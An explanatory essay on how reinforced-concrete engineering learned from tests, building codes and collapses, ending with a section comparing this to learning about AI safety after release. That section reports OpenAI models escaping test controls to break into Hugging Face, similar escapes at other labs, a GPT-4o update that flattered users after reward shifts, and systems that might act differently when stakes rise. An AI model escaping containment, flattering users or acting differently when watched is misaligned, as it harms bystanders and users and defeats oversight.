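Koenen's method did not settle how German companies designed. Buchenau and Kuban's *Time to Re-Evaluate* reports that after the Monier patent lapsed in 1894, there was no uniform theory of how iron and concrete worked together, and companies relied on their own designs and load tests. Knowledge could also spread informally. In 1895 the contractor Brenzinger built a malthouse extension at Dinglingen, in south-west Germany, with the flat iron stirrups typical of Hennebique's system, although Hennebique's company never listed him as a licensee. Buchenau and Kuban could not establish how he had learned the system, and no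 structural calculations survive. The thickened ends of the main beams are much longer than on the drawings. The malthouse is still in use, though some of its iron has corroded and the concrete over it has come away.

In Britain, companies had more reason to keep their knowledge secret. Cusack counts over 50 reinforced concrete systems in 1904, whose owners guarded the technical details and went to court over them. Hennebique's was the most successful. Between 1897 and 1908 his British agent, L. G. Mouchel, was responsible for more than 130 framed buildings, in which columns, beams and floors formed a continuous skeleton. Mouchel told an audience that "no skill and no mental effort is required" of the workmen. Cusack nevertheless found no serious failure during Mouchel's agency, apart from a failed test in Manchester in 1902, after which Mouchel still won the contract.

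Her explanation is that Hennebique and Mouchel worked empirically, made their structures much stronger than necessary, and tested every one after building it. Mouchel or a partner also usually supervised the engineers. The extra concrete and steel, which the customer paid for, made up for what the designers did not know.

A load test on a finished floor is in one way weaker evidence than breaking a beam in a laboratory, because it shows only that the floor held that weight on that day, not how much more it could have held. But it tests the real structure, including any mistakes the workmen made, so the tester doesn't have to generalize from a specimen. Hyatt's published beam tests could not provide this direct evidence about anyone else's building.

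### Laboratories and comparable tests

In 1890 the Austrian Society of Engineers and Architects formed a committee to test arches. According to *The affirmation of vaults in concrete and reinforced concrete*, builders in the Austro-Hungarian Empire were slow to accept concrete because information was scarce and the theory incomplete. The committee built arches of 10 and 23 metres in plain concrete, Monier's reinforced concrete, brick, quarry stone and iron, and also tested small vaults for floors. The committee tested rival materials side by side, whereas earlier each company had tested its own material.

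Concrete and the Monier system did very well in the Austrian arch tests. Stegmann is cautious about the results because there were too few tests and some of the abutments, the supports that an arch pushes outwards against, caused problems. If an abutment moves, the arch can fail at a load that has little to do with the strength of its brick or concrete. The results were therefore good evidence that concrete deserved to be used alongside the older materials, but weaker evidence of how much stronger one arch was than another.

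The concrete industry also initiated much of this independent work. Victor Brausewetter, a concrete builder, proposed the Austrian tests. The German Concrete Association, founded in 1898, had the laboratories of technical universities carry out its test programmes, and its president, Eugen Dyckerhoff, openly regarded the results as a selling point. Companies then advertised their work with the laboratories as a mark of quality. The arrangement could still produce good measurements, because a laboratory's reputation depended on testing many firms' products by the same method.

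Emil Mörsch, an engineer at Wayss & Freytag, made the best use of such measurements. Around 1900 almost every company had its own way of calculating reinforced concrete, often one outsiders couldn't follow, and damage to buildings kept revealing faults in these theories. Mörsch had the Stuttgart Materials Testing Institute carry out experiments, used the results to decide which methods of calculation were sound, and published them in a 1902 book that went through many editions and became a standard work.

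The Stuttgart institute ran these tests as a paid service in a closed laboratory, without publicity. Stegmann contrasts them with the companies' public demonstrations, which played no part in Mörsch's theory. But Mörsch referred to the Stuttgart tests in his book, where other engineers could follow the argument from measurement to formula. They could not tell whether his employer had withheld any results.

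### How tests became rules

The earliest of these rules covered cement, because calculations are unreliable if its strength varies widely from barrel to barrel. In 1868 the Berlin chemist Wilhelm Michaëlis published precise information about the best mixture of raw materials for Portland cement. Germany's first cement standard followed in 1878, a year after Hyatt's book, and public building projects had to comply with it. Buchenau and Kuban credit the standard with building confidence in the material. The standard also removed one of the main reasons two honest testers might disagree. Hyatt's tests, which used specially prepared cement, had not done this.

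Rules for whole structures took much longer. In December 1900 the French Minister of Public Works appointed a commission on reinforced concrete. Builders' methods of calculation at the time contained, in Martin's translation, "essential differences and even absolute contradictions". The commission brought together government engineers and contractors, including Hennebique and Edmond Coignet, the son of François. Over the next five years it tested beams, slabs and columns in the laboratory of the state engineering school, and broke a floor, a slab, a footbridge and a retaining wall left over from the Paris Exhibition of 1900.

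The commission's measurements over several months showed that concrete goes on shrinking for a long time as it hardens, which some builders had denied, and that the shrinkage changes how concrete and metal share the load. The commission put the stiffness of steel at about 10 times that of concrete under working loads, but warned that the ratio could double or triple by the time the concrete crushed. This may partly explain why Hyatt arrived at a ratio of 20.

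The commission also confirmed that steel wound in a spiral around a column strengthens it far more than the same weight of straight bars. Squeezed concrete swells sideways, and the spiral holds it in. Armand Considère, who wrote the commission's report, had a financial interest in this result. According to von Behr's *The Influence of Standards and Regulations for Steel and Reinforced Concrete*, he patented such a column and went into business against Hennebique immediately after they had both worked on the commission. The French rules let a designer load ordinary concrete to 28 per cent of its crushing strength, and well-spiralled concrete to as much as 60 per cent. Considère defended the rule by pointing out that engineers in Germany and Austria had repeated the experiments and adopted almost identical regulations. If those engineers had no share in his patent, their agreement is more reassuring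 than his own report.

The rules appeared in 1906 and at first applied only to public works. They required calculations by "scientific methods resting on experimental data" and banned purely empirical formulas. They also kept the load test. Before a floor went into service, engineers had to put its full intended load on it for at least 24 hours, and the sag had to stop growing within 15 hours. Engineers had to record any measurements that might be useful to engineering science, so that each structure would add to the evidence for the next.

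Prussia had issued its rules two years earlier, in 1904. Kuban finds that they gave Berlin's builders a common calculation procedure, specified where the reinforcement should go in beams and columns, and made building permits more predictable. More companies then entered a market that one firm had dominated. Von Behr dates the first Swiss rules to 1909, the Dutch to 1912 and the British to 1915, thirty-eight years after Hyatt's book.

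Governments that agreed on tests still disagreed on how much risk to take, a choice that no load test could determine. For one common mix of concrete, the French rules allowed a working stress of 637 pounds per square inch, while foreign rules allowed 380. The French used a larger fraction of the crushing strength, and they measured that strength after 90 days instead of 28, which gave the concrete more time to harden.

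### Starting again in America

American engineers were still short of usable data in 1905. Several engineering societies and the cement manufacturers had formed a Joint Committee to recommend design formulas. Its testing subcommittee complained, in a report that Lesley reprinted in *Concrete Factories*, that the earlier American tests were "scattered and somewhat fragmentary" and that experimenters had often failed to report the details.

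The committee asked some twelve engineering schools to run tests during one school year, but their results were not fully comparable either. Each school used its own workers to make the test pieces and its own methods to load them, and the committee had no money to send inspectors. It therefore proposed to do most of the work in one government laboratory at St Louis, with the same experienced team throughout. The testers would blend several brands of cement that had each passed fixed tests, and break some specimens after a week and others after a year. By December 1906 at least fifty men worked at the laboratory.

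The committee's list included how well concrete grips iron, how much it expands when heated, how it withstands fire, and what difference the amount and position of the bars make. Hyatt had published results on all of these in 1877. The committee was right not to treat his results as settled. They came from one man's cement and choice of beams, and American engineers now had to write rules for thousands of builders using whatever sand and gravel they had nearby.

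In February 1910, the association of cement users that later became the American Concrete Institute (ACI) published a model code, *Standard Building Regulations for the Use of Reinforced Concrete*. It defined reinforced concrete as an "approved" concrete strengthened with metal. But a model code isn't binding until a city adopts it and employs someone to approve the concrete.

### The collapses in Paris, Basel and Long Beach

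Von Behr attributes the official action in several countries to collapses, so governments did not write these rules only because the research was ready. In France, the failure of a footbridge at the Exhibition drew immediate press attention, and the minister appointed his commission by the end of that year.

In August 1901 the Bären, a hotel being built in Basel with Hennebique's system, collapsed and killed several workmen. Accounts usually blame several causes, including poor concrete, careless supervision and design faults, so it is difficult to say how much a better theory would have helped. The collapse did damage the idea that a successful patented building system guaranteed a safe building.

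The cause is clearer for the Bixby Hotel in Long Beach, California, where the central wing fell on 9 November 1906 and killed nine or ten workers. The first reports conflicted, but a month later Wairarapa Age's *Collapse of a Hotel* (1906) reported that engineers agreed that labourers had removed the supports under the top floor before the concrete had set. Concrete cannot carry even its own weight until it sets. The top floor dropped, crushed the supports below it, and brought down the storeys underneath. Some experts also criticised the hotel's combination of concrete frames and hollow clay tiles. The disaster led to closer scrutiny of building methods and inspection.

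Builders did not need new research to prevent the hotel collapse at Long Beach. The French rules required them to leave the supports in place until the concrete could bear the load, and an American trade magazine, Cement Age, printed those rules in English the same month the hotel fell. Hyatt's tests could not have prevented the collapse, because he and Kirkaldy broke finished beams. The French ministry made a similar point when it rejected a popular way of calculating safety, in which designers imagined the load on a structure growing until the structure broke. "No work has ever perished by the proportional amplification of the loads," the ministry wrote in its circular, blaming accidents and hidden flaws instead. That is a fair description of Long Beach, though it is surely too sweeping as a general claim, since people do overload floors.

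### How much trial and error remained

By about 1910, a competent engineer no longer had to learn from a collapse whether iron near the bottom of a beam would hold, or roughly how much of it a floor needed. Hyatt's data helped a few Californians reach that point sooner. Agreed-upon cement tests let one builder rely on another's figures, and theory let engineers apply those figures to untested structures. University laboratories gave officials results they could believe. Enforceable codes then required builders to use this knowledge even if they had never read the research.

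The popular claim about Hyatt is therefore true on a small scale. Continental Europe is the closest comparison for what might have happened without him, since its engineers seem to have managed without his book. Some of their structures collapsed, but they also broke many arches and slabs to test them. Without Hyatt, American builders might well have run similar tests a few years later, or copied the Europeans.

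Some problems still came to light only in real buildings. Designers continued to put up structures whose behaviour they could not fully calculate. The engineer of the Victoria Warehouse in Berlin, built in 1910–11, calculated its beams and columns separately, although they were joined so that they bent together. Kuban found no calculation for the effect of wind on the building as a whole. The first publications on calculating such rigid frames had appeared in 1907, but these methods were not yet in ordinary use. Other faults took longer to show and misled even engineers who had studied the tests carefully.

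Workmanship was the largest gap. The Berlin Aquarium, finished in 1913, had a specialist contractor and one of the city's first properly calculated rigid frames, and Prussian rules had been in force for nine years. When engineers examined the damaged building in 1953, they found that the reinforcement did not match the drawings and that about 40 per cent of the long bars planned for the beams were missing. The building had stood for forty years without anyone noticing, and it is still used as an aquarium.

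## Where did published tests mislead concrete engineers?

Published tests misled concrete engineers in four main ways, although most of the measurements were sound. Engineers applied results to beams outside the range tested, misread what their instruments recorded, applied the strength of small beams to large ones, and stopped observing beams before slow changes had appeared. Many of the affected buildings stood anyway because designers had left a margin. This margin is usually measured by the factor of safety, which is the load that would break a structure divided by the load it is meant to carry. A floor meant to carry 100 pounds per square foot that breaks at 250 has a factor of 2.5.

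### Hyatt's advice on the amount of iron

In the 1878 patent, Hyatt drew a safety rule from the discovery that some beams snap and others bend first. He wrote that if the iron ties were stronger than the concrete in compression, the floor would give warning before it fell, as a timber floor does. The rule is only half right. Adding iron to a very lightly reinforced beam makes it bend slowly instead of snapping, but with too much iron the beam fails suddenly again.

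A beam with very little steel is hardly stronger than plain concrete. When the concrete cracks, the tension it was carrying passes to the steel all at once, and the steel can't hold it. Westergaard and Slater (1921), in *Moments and Stresses in Slabs*, estimated that a beam with about 0.2 per cent steel, as a share of the beam's width times the depth to the steel, is only as strong as one with none. They called this an indication rather than a fact, because none of the beams they studied had less than 0.49 per cent.

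In a beam with a moderate amount of iron, the tie yields before the concrete above it reaches its full strength. The yielding tie stretches a long way under a nearly constant pull, so cracks open and the floor sags visibly. If the beam has too much iron, the concrete at the top crushes with little warning while the tie is still short of yielding. Following Hyatt's words would produce this second kind of beam.

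His method of calculation may explain the mistake. In the invented beam used earlier, 10 inches wide with the tie 11 inches below the top, Hyatt's rule makes tie and concrete equally strong at 1.2 square inches of iron. But that figure relies on iron that holds to 50,000 pounds per square inch, and real wrought iron yields at perhaps 30,000. An appendix to the American code of 1956 limited the steel in a beam of ordinary concrete to

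0.40 × (crushing strength ÷ yield strength) × width × depth to steel

which for this beam is 0.40 × (2,000 ÷ 30,000) × 10 × 11 = 2.9 square inches. By Hyatt's calculation, a beam with 2 square inches would have ties stronger than its concrete, yet the iron would really yield first and the beam would bend. He may have described such beams accurately and misunderstood why they bent. A builder who followed the advice and put in 4 square inches would have got a beam that crushed.

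Later laboratory tests made the limits clearer. *Tests of Reinforced Concrete Beams* (Talbot, 1907) describes a series from 1906 that included four beams with the same 1.65 per cent of steel but different concrete. The steel yielded in the beam with the richest mix, a poorly mixed beam crushed at the top, and the other two failed along slanting cracks. Designers therefore have to allow for the fact that an amount of steel that is moderate in good concrete can be too much in bad concrete. Modern codes set both a minimum and a maximum amount of steel so that the steel yields first, which gives people some chance to get out. A sagging beam may also pass part of its load to its neighbours.

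Misreading Hyatt was not the only reason people favoured heavy reinforcement, since extra steel also seems cautious. *Steel Stresses in Flat Slabs* (1914) complained that "the uninformed" usually insisted on so much steel that the concrete became the weaker part. Designers kept the everyday stress in concrete to a fraction of its crushing strength, which kept most heavily reinforced beams far from failure. But that margin could not make an overloaded beam fail gradually.

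### Flat slabs and the missing moment

A flat slab is a concrete floor that rests directly on columns, without beams. The American engineer C. A. P. Turner built the first building with such floors in Minneapolis in 1906. The city allowed it only as an experiment and required the floor to carry almost three times its design load without sagging more than ⅝ inch. It sagged ¼ inch. By 1914 Turner claimed to have put the system into about $200 million worth of buildings and bridges.

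Engineers disagreed on how much steel flat slab floors needed. In 1910, the engineer Angus McMillan designed the same 20-foot-square panel by six methods then in use, and the steel ranged from 549 pounds by Turner's method to 2,189 pounds (reproduced in Faulkes, *The Design of Flat Slab Structures*, 1974). Customers understandably asked Turner for bonds guaranteeing that the finished floor would pass a load test.

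The floors kept passing their load tests. From 1910, engineers also measured how much the steel stretched under load and used this to calculate the bending moment the slab was resisting. The stresses were low, which seemed to confirm that Turner was right to use so little steel.

In 1914 a young Boston engineer, J. R. Nichols, showed that this could not be the whole story. *Statical Limitations upon the Steel Requirement in Reinforced Concrete Flat Slab Floors* (1914) applied statics, the rules for forces on objects at rest, to a square panel inside a large floor with the same load on every panel. Let W be the load on the panel and L its span, and treat the columns as points at its corners. Now cut the panel in half along the line midway between two rows of columns:

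- Half the panel carries W ÷ 2, and the centre of that load is L ÷ 4 from the line of columns.
- The floor is the same on both sides of the midway line, so neither side can be holding the other up. The same is true along the two edges that run from the columns to the midway line. The columns must therefore support the whole W ÷ 2.
- The load tries to turn the half-panel about the line of columns with a moment of (W ÷ 2) × (L ÷ 4) = WL ÷ 8.
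- Only the slab's resistance to bending can balance this. Its resistance over the columns, where the top is in tension, and its resistance at the midway line, where the bottom is in tension, must add up to WL ÷ 8.

Real columns have width, and flat slabs often rest on broad column heads. For a round head of diameter c and a span of L, Nichols multiplied the total moment by (1 − 2c ÷ 3L)². A head one-fifth as wide as the span reduces the moment by about a quarter. The calculation gives the total moment but not how the slab divides it between its parts. Nichols compared this to being told that three stones weigh 6 pounds together, which means the heaviest weighs at least 2 pounds but doesn't tell you what any one stone weighs.

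Turner dismissed Nichols's paper as "mere algebraic deductions" and accused him of treating a slab as if it were a beam. Turner's better argument was his experience, since he claimed to have designed between 1,000 and 2,000 of these structures. H. T. Eddy, a professor in Minnesota, supplied a theory based on the fact that a material stretched in one direction narrows in the other. Eddy believed that this let a slab resist less moment than the load applied. Faulkes calls the treatment erroneous and its agreement with the measured stresses accidental. Eddy was also not impartial, since he and Turner wrote a textbook together, *Concrete-Steel Construction* (1914).

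Still, Turner's side had measurements from six tested floors, in which the moment calculated from the stretch of the steel was only 30 to 74 per cent of the total Nichols required. Either statics did not apply to slabs, or there was an error in the calculation of moment from stretch.

There was a clue in one of the tests. If every part of the slab behaves elastically, the moment should stay the same fraction of WL however heavy the load is. Westergaard and Slater collected these figures from a test slab at Purdue University:

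| Load (pounds per square foot) | Moment worked out from the steel, as a fraction of WL |
|---|---|
| 150 | 0.015 |
| 300 | 0.025 |
| 450 | 0.040 |
| 600 | 0.054 |

The fraction more than tripled. The laws of statics were the same at each load, so the steel must have been taking over force that something else had been carrying.

Slater identified most of it by studying 84 simple beams under measured loads, so he knew their bending moments. In these beams too, the measured stress in the steel was below the calculated stress. At a crack the steel carries nearly all the tension, but between cracks the concrete still grips the bar and carries part of it. The instruments recorded the average stretch over a length that included both, 8 to 15 inches in the slab tests, so the readings understated the peak stress at the cracks. In lightly reinforced beams at low loads, the measured stress could be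 as little as a quarter of the calculated stress.

The instruments had therefore measured stretch correctly, but the engineers had wrongly assumed that the steel carried all the tension. Nichols's theory exposed the conflict, and a better-designed test explained it. Turner was right that his floors were strong at the loads tested. But concrete is unreliable in tension because it carries less as cracks spread.

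American rules had already compromised on a total bending moment below WL ÷ 8. An early committee set it at 0.107WL. In its 1920 code the ACI reduced it to 0.09WL, which is 72 per cent of WL ÷ 8 with the same allowance for column heads. The ACI did not reverse this after Slater's explanation the next year. In 1928 it did at least restrict the rule to floors like those tested, with three or more rows of panels in each direction and panels not much longer than they were wide.

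A California committee later adopted a more general method that, unlike the old rule, obeyed statics. The new method gave higher moments, and the committee removed the discrepancy by cutting the calculated moments over the columns by 40 per cent. The ACI restored something close to the full moment only in 1971.

Floors were designed this way for half a century and survived. *Deflections of Multiple-Panel Reinforced Concrete Floor Slabs* (1965) suggests that slabs may owe their good behaviour in normal use mainly to the tensile strength of the concrete. In *Test of a Flat Slab Reinforced with Welded Wire Fabric* (1966), a nine-panel floor designed by the old rule had hardly cracked at its design load. Neighbouring panels can also help by holding a loaded panel's edges in place, but that help largely disappears when every panel is loaded.

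The factor of safety also helped keep slabs with too little steel standing, though it was smaller than some designers claimed. They divided the breaking strength of the steel by the stress allowed in use and got nearly 4. Westergaard and Slater found no basis for this, because a beam fails at about the load that makes its steel yield. In the beams they studied, the steel yielded at about 40,000 pounds per square inch. With an allowed stress of 16,000, the ratio is 2.5, and the beams carried about 10 per cent more than this implies, for a factor of 2.75. A slab with only 72 per cent of the steel that statics requires would then have a factor of about 2, close to what L. J. Mensch, one of Turner's critics, had estimated for flat slabs in 1914. That was enough to keep a floor standing, but it gave the owner less safety than he had been promised.

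### The warehouse roof at Wilkins

On 17 August 1955, about 4,000 square feet of roof at the Wilkins Air Force Depot in Shelby, Ohio, fell suddenly while carrying only its own weight. Cracks had appeared two weeks earlier, and staff had put temporary props under the damaged girder. According to UNC Charlotte's summary of the engineering investigations, the design, materials and workmanship all met the standards of the day.

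The warehouse was 400 feet wide, and each concrete frame crossed it in six spans of 67 feet. The designers had relied on the concrete alone to resist shear and left out stirrups, the steel loops that cross slanting cracks and hold the two sides together. The cracks opened just past the ends of the top bars, and with no stirrups across them, hardly anything remained to carry the shear.

Engineers had known for decades that slanting cracks could break a beam. Wu (1956), in *An Investigation of Diagonal Tensions in Reinforced Concrete Beams*, traces a sound formula for stirrups back to 1899 and says leading engineers of the time rejected it because they did not understand its basis. The difficulty was knowing when a beam could safely do without stirrups. Codes judged this by shear stress, roughly the shear force divided by the beam's width times its depth. If a laboratory beam failed at a certain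 stress, designers assumed that a much larger beam would fail at about the same stress.

The beams behind this assumption were mostly small. Talbot's were 8 inches wide and 11 inches deep. *An Investigation of Web Stresses in Reinforced Concrete Beams* (Richart, 1927) reported on 139 beams from the same Illinois laboratory, with the steel 10 to 21 inches below the top. Richart warned that rules drawn from such tests might not hold for "new and untried types of members", shortly after new specifications had considerably raised the allowed shear stress.

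For a programme to build concrete ships in the First World War, Slater, Lord and Zipprodt (1926), in *Shear Tests of Reinforced Concrete Beams*, also tested some much larger beams, up to 10 feet deep. But these generally had stirrups or other steel to resist shear. Slater and his colleagues acknowledged that long, slender beams would need separate tests, but called the question unimportant in practice because such beams would usually fail by bending before shear became a problem. The Wilkins girders, which were long beams without stirrups, failed in shear.

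Deep beams without stirrups are weaker than engineers would expect from tests of small beams because of how they crack. A crack can still carry some shear because gravel sticking out of one face catches on the other. In a deeper beam, the cracks away from the steel tend to be wider, but the gravel is no bigger, so the faces lock together less well. Some researchers put more weight on energy. A large beam stores more energy for each square inch of new crack, so a crack spreads more easily once it starts. In either explanation, stirrups help because they hold the crack closed.

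The investigators instead blamed a lengthwise pull on the girders. Concrete shrinks as it dries and contracts in cold weather, and joints between the two 200-foot halves of each frame should have let it move, but the steel plates in the joints had apparently locked together. At the Portland Cement Association's laboratory, engineers tested some beams in bending alone and others in bending with a lengthwise pull. The beams with the pull failed in the same way as the warehouse frames.

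This was good evidence that tension contributed, and it fits the survival of warehouses with working joints. But the tests compared small beams only with other small beams, so they could not reveal an effect of size. A later paper, *Inflection points as statical supports are responsible for structural failure*, instead blames the design at the points where the bending changes direction. Size, tension and the missing steel probably all mattered, but the evidence can't establish the exact share of each.

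A second warehouse roof fell in September 1956 at Robins Air Force Base in Georgia, even though it had been built to a revised plan with longer top bars and a few light stirrups. The Air Force stopped building the design and strengthened existing frames with tensioned steel straps. The ACI tightened its rules on shear in 1956. Some of the research that followed the collapse still used smaller beams, including Wu's 21 specimens, which measured 8 inches by 14.

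Collins and Kuchma (1999), in *How Safe Are Our Large, Lightly Reinforced Concrete Beams, Slabs, and Footings?*, reported extensive tests of the size effect and warned that the American rules could still be "very unconservative" for such members. Since 2019 the ACI code has reduced the shear strength of beams without adequate stirrups by the factor

√(2 ÷ (1 + d ÷ 10))

where d is the depth to the steel in inches. At 10 inches, the depth in Talbot's beams, the factor is 1 and there is no reduction. At 40 inches it is 0.63, so a designer who relied on the small-beam stress would overestimate the strength by more than half.

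A collapse at Wilkins exposed the danger. The roof should have been able to carry snow with a margin to spare, but it fell under its own weight. The 1956 appendix specified an overall factor of safety between 1.8 and 2.4, with higher values where more of the load came from the building's contents or snow, because engineers can predict those loads less well than the weight of concrete. A factor in that range can absorb ordinary errors in loads and materials, but it gives little protection if the designer has misjudged how the structure will fail.

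### Beams that kept on sagging

Most load tests last hours or days, while a floor carries its load for decades. Concrete keeps deforming slowly under a lasting load, an effect engineers now call creep. Creep adds to the shrinkage that the French commission had measured. A floor could therefore pass the load test in the French rules and still sag much more over the following months.

In the 1920s the British engineer Oscar Faber measured how much more concrete beams sag when a load stays on them. He made small beams, hung different weights from the middle of some of them, and recorded their sag for 36 weeks. A beam with a 30-pound weight sagged 0.35 inch when he loaded it and 1.02 inches by the end. A beam carrying only its own weight went from 0.3 inch to 0.85 inch.

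Shrinkage alone could produce some of this. Steel near the bottom of a beam resists the shrinking there while the top shrinks freely, so the beam curves downwards. To separate the two effects, Faber made two more beams with equal steel at top and bottom, so that shrinkage would not bend them. At first they sagged at almost the same rate as the others. The more heavily stressed beams also sagged more than the lightly stressed ones, which shrinkage could not explain. When he unloaded one beam, it recovered only the part of the sag that had appeared as soon as he loaded it.

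Faber concluded that, at a stress of 1,000 pounds per square inch, creep and shrinkage after 36 weeks were each about twice the immediate shortening of the concrete, so the total was about five times what a short test would show. At 600 pounds per square inch it was about six times, because shrinkage stays the same when the load is lighter. At 1,400 pounds per square inch the same reasoning gives about 4.4 times, but Faber reported 3.5 times, so his rule was only approximate.

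The extra deformation also moves load from the concrete to the steel. A bar that lies in the compressed part of a beam or runs up a column has to shorten with the concrete around it. Faber calculated that the compressive stress in such a bar in one of his beams had risen from about 3,500 to over 15,000 pounds per square inch. A thin bar under that much compression can buckle outwards and burst the concrete unless closely spaced ties hold it in place.

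Builders already knew from real structures that columns with long bars and few ties were weak, and longer tests later explained why. Faber thought the safety of reinforced concrete rested on large-scale practical experience rather than on laboratory tests. He pointed to buildings that had carried their full load for well over twelve years and said failures of reputable designs were practically unknown.

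The danger was also limited because once the steel in a well-tied column yields, it takes on little more stress and the concrete carries any further load. Creep therefore caused sagging floors and cracked walls more often than collapse. But Faber was unsure how well his small beams represented thick columns, which dry much more slowly, and 36 weeks was still short compared with the life of a building.

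## How much of AI safety is still learned after release?

Developers still learn about many faults in their AI systems after the public starts using them, although tests now stop some models before release. Learning this way is easier with software than with concrete, because a company can see how people use a new model within hours and restore the old one in about a day, whereas Faber had to wait years to see whether buildings held up.

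OpenAI described its practice in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. According to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model passes through three stages, with a safety review before each move. Engineers first train and test it on computers cut off from the internet. Employees then use it for real work, and it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Finally, OpenAI releases it to the public.

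Developers already learn from use in the middle stage. OpenAI paused the internal deployment of a model built for long tasks after it caused incidents, and turned those incidents into new tests. The company also replays records of employees' coding sessions to see how a new model behaves in them, a method *How we measure alignment* (2026) calls deployment simulation.

Public release can be gradual too. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to selected organisations in September 2026, and paying customers and outside developers were due to follow within days, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers had access to its strongest cybersecurity abilities. After a release, software blocks requests that look dangerous, while AI agents and human reviewers search for misuse across accounts. If they find a fault, the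 company can change the model's instructions, retrain it, restrict access or withdraw it.

A small first group of users will find common faults but may miss rare ones. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in 100,000 each day. If 10,000 people try the model for two weeks, the expected number of cases is 10,000 × 14 ÷ 100,000 = 1.4, and there is about a one-in-four chance of no case at all. Once 100 million people use the model daily, the same fault harms 1,000 of them a day. Even then, the fault will be found only if somebody recognises that the model caused the harm.

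### The case for learning from use

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI wrote that it treats safety as a science, "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". Iterative deployment means releasing a series of gradually more capable systems and using experience with each to make the next safer. It also gives people time to get used to the technology. The approach depends on steps small enough that one model's faults are a useful guide to the next model's.

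In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they can make much use of it. In high-stakes fields, regulation and ordinary caution slow it further. This leaves time to find faults while the stakes are still low. Like Wildavsky, they put more trust in limiting damage and recovering from it than in foreseeing every danger.

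One of their examples is a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. Real use exposed problems that Epic's tests had missed, but the patients involved had not volunteered to test the tool.

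There is some evidence that society copes with advances in AI. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI recalled that when computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, by conversing about as convincingly as people, "not much about the world changed". That is only modest evidence about later systems, because holding a conversation gives a program little power, while an agent with access to a company's computers has a good deal more.

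### The case against

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people can learn from a failure only if someone survives it. Researchers can study and correct AI systems that are too weak to overpower humanity. At some point they may build one that is strong enough to do so, and every correction they made on the weaker systems then has to work on it the first time. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach for repairs after launch.

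Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a moment will come. They think an organisation would not trust a system with important decisions until it had performed reliably in less important ones, and that controls outside the model could limit what it did. This is a good reply to the scenario in which an untried machine is suddenly put in charge. It is weaker if a system can behave well when the stakes are low and differently when they are high, because a good record on small tasks would then be poor evidence of how it would handle large ones.

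Even if AI progress is gradual, experience with weaker systems might not reveal how stronger ones fail. Concrete beams also grew larger gradually, but the long girders at Wilkins failed in a way that Slater and his colleagues had not expected. A reader can accept this point and still find Yudkowsky and Soares far too confident of disaster.

OpenAI partly accepts the point. For the worst harms it tracks, its policy is to reduce the risk before release instead of waiting for users to report problems. Its *Preparedness Framework* forbids releasing a model with "High" capability in an area such as cyberattacks until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For "Critical" capability, the highest level, the framework also requires safeguards during development.

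The other objection is that third parties haven't consented. People who open ChatGPT have at least chosen to use it, unlike those whose computers an agent breaks into. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test before any release, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to 日本時事新聞, the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. Axios noted in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that Anthropic and Meta had reported similar escapes from their own test environments.

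It was fairly safe to assume that a concrete beam tested in Kirkaldy's machine could not injure anyone across town. An AI agent could harm people outside the laboratory during a test, so finding errors there protects bystanders only as well as the test environment contains the agent.

Defenders of learning from experience can fairly say that OpenAI learned from the break-in. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, strengthened its isolation and monitoring, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It then argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. OpenAI called the incident a warning shot, but a mild failure won't necessarily come before a severe one.

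### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT. The update turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the update got through testing.

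The company had run several kinds of test:

- Automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI measured deception and false statements too, but mainly to follow progress, not to block a launch.
- In an A/B test, which gives the new version to some users and compares their responses with other users', the people who tried it seemed to like it.
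- Experts spent time talking to the model. Some worried about its changed tone and style, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

None of the required tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and a few experts' unease, and it relied on the results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The training helps explain why the numbers were good. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write answers that score well. The score combines several signals, such as correctness and safety, each with its own weight. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

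A hypothetical example shows how this can happen gradually. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on user ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.770 | 0.630 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.725 | 0.675 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.680 | 0.720 |

The first shift in weight leaves the frank answer ahead, so an engineer who tested that change alone would see no problem. A second shift of the same size puts the frank answer behind. OpenAI similarly reported that each change had looked beneficial individually, and that the changes may have caused the problem only in combination.

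The A/B test was a poor check on this because it measured whether users liked the model, which is what the training had just rewarded. As with the steel in Turner's flat slabs, the measurements may well have been accurate, but the conclusion drawn from them was wrong.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The whole response was very quick compared with the recall of any physical product.

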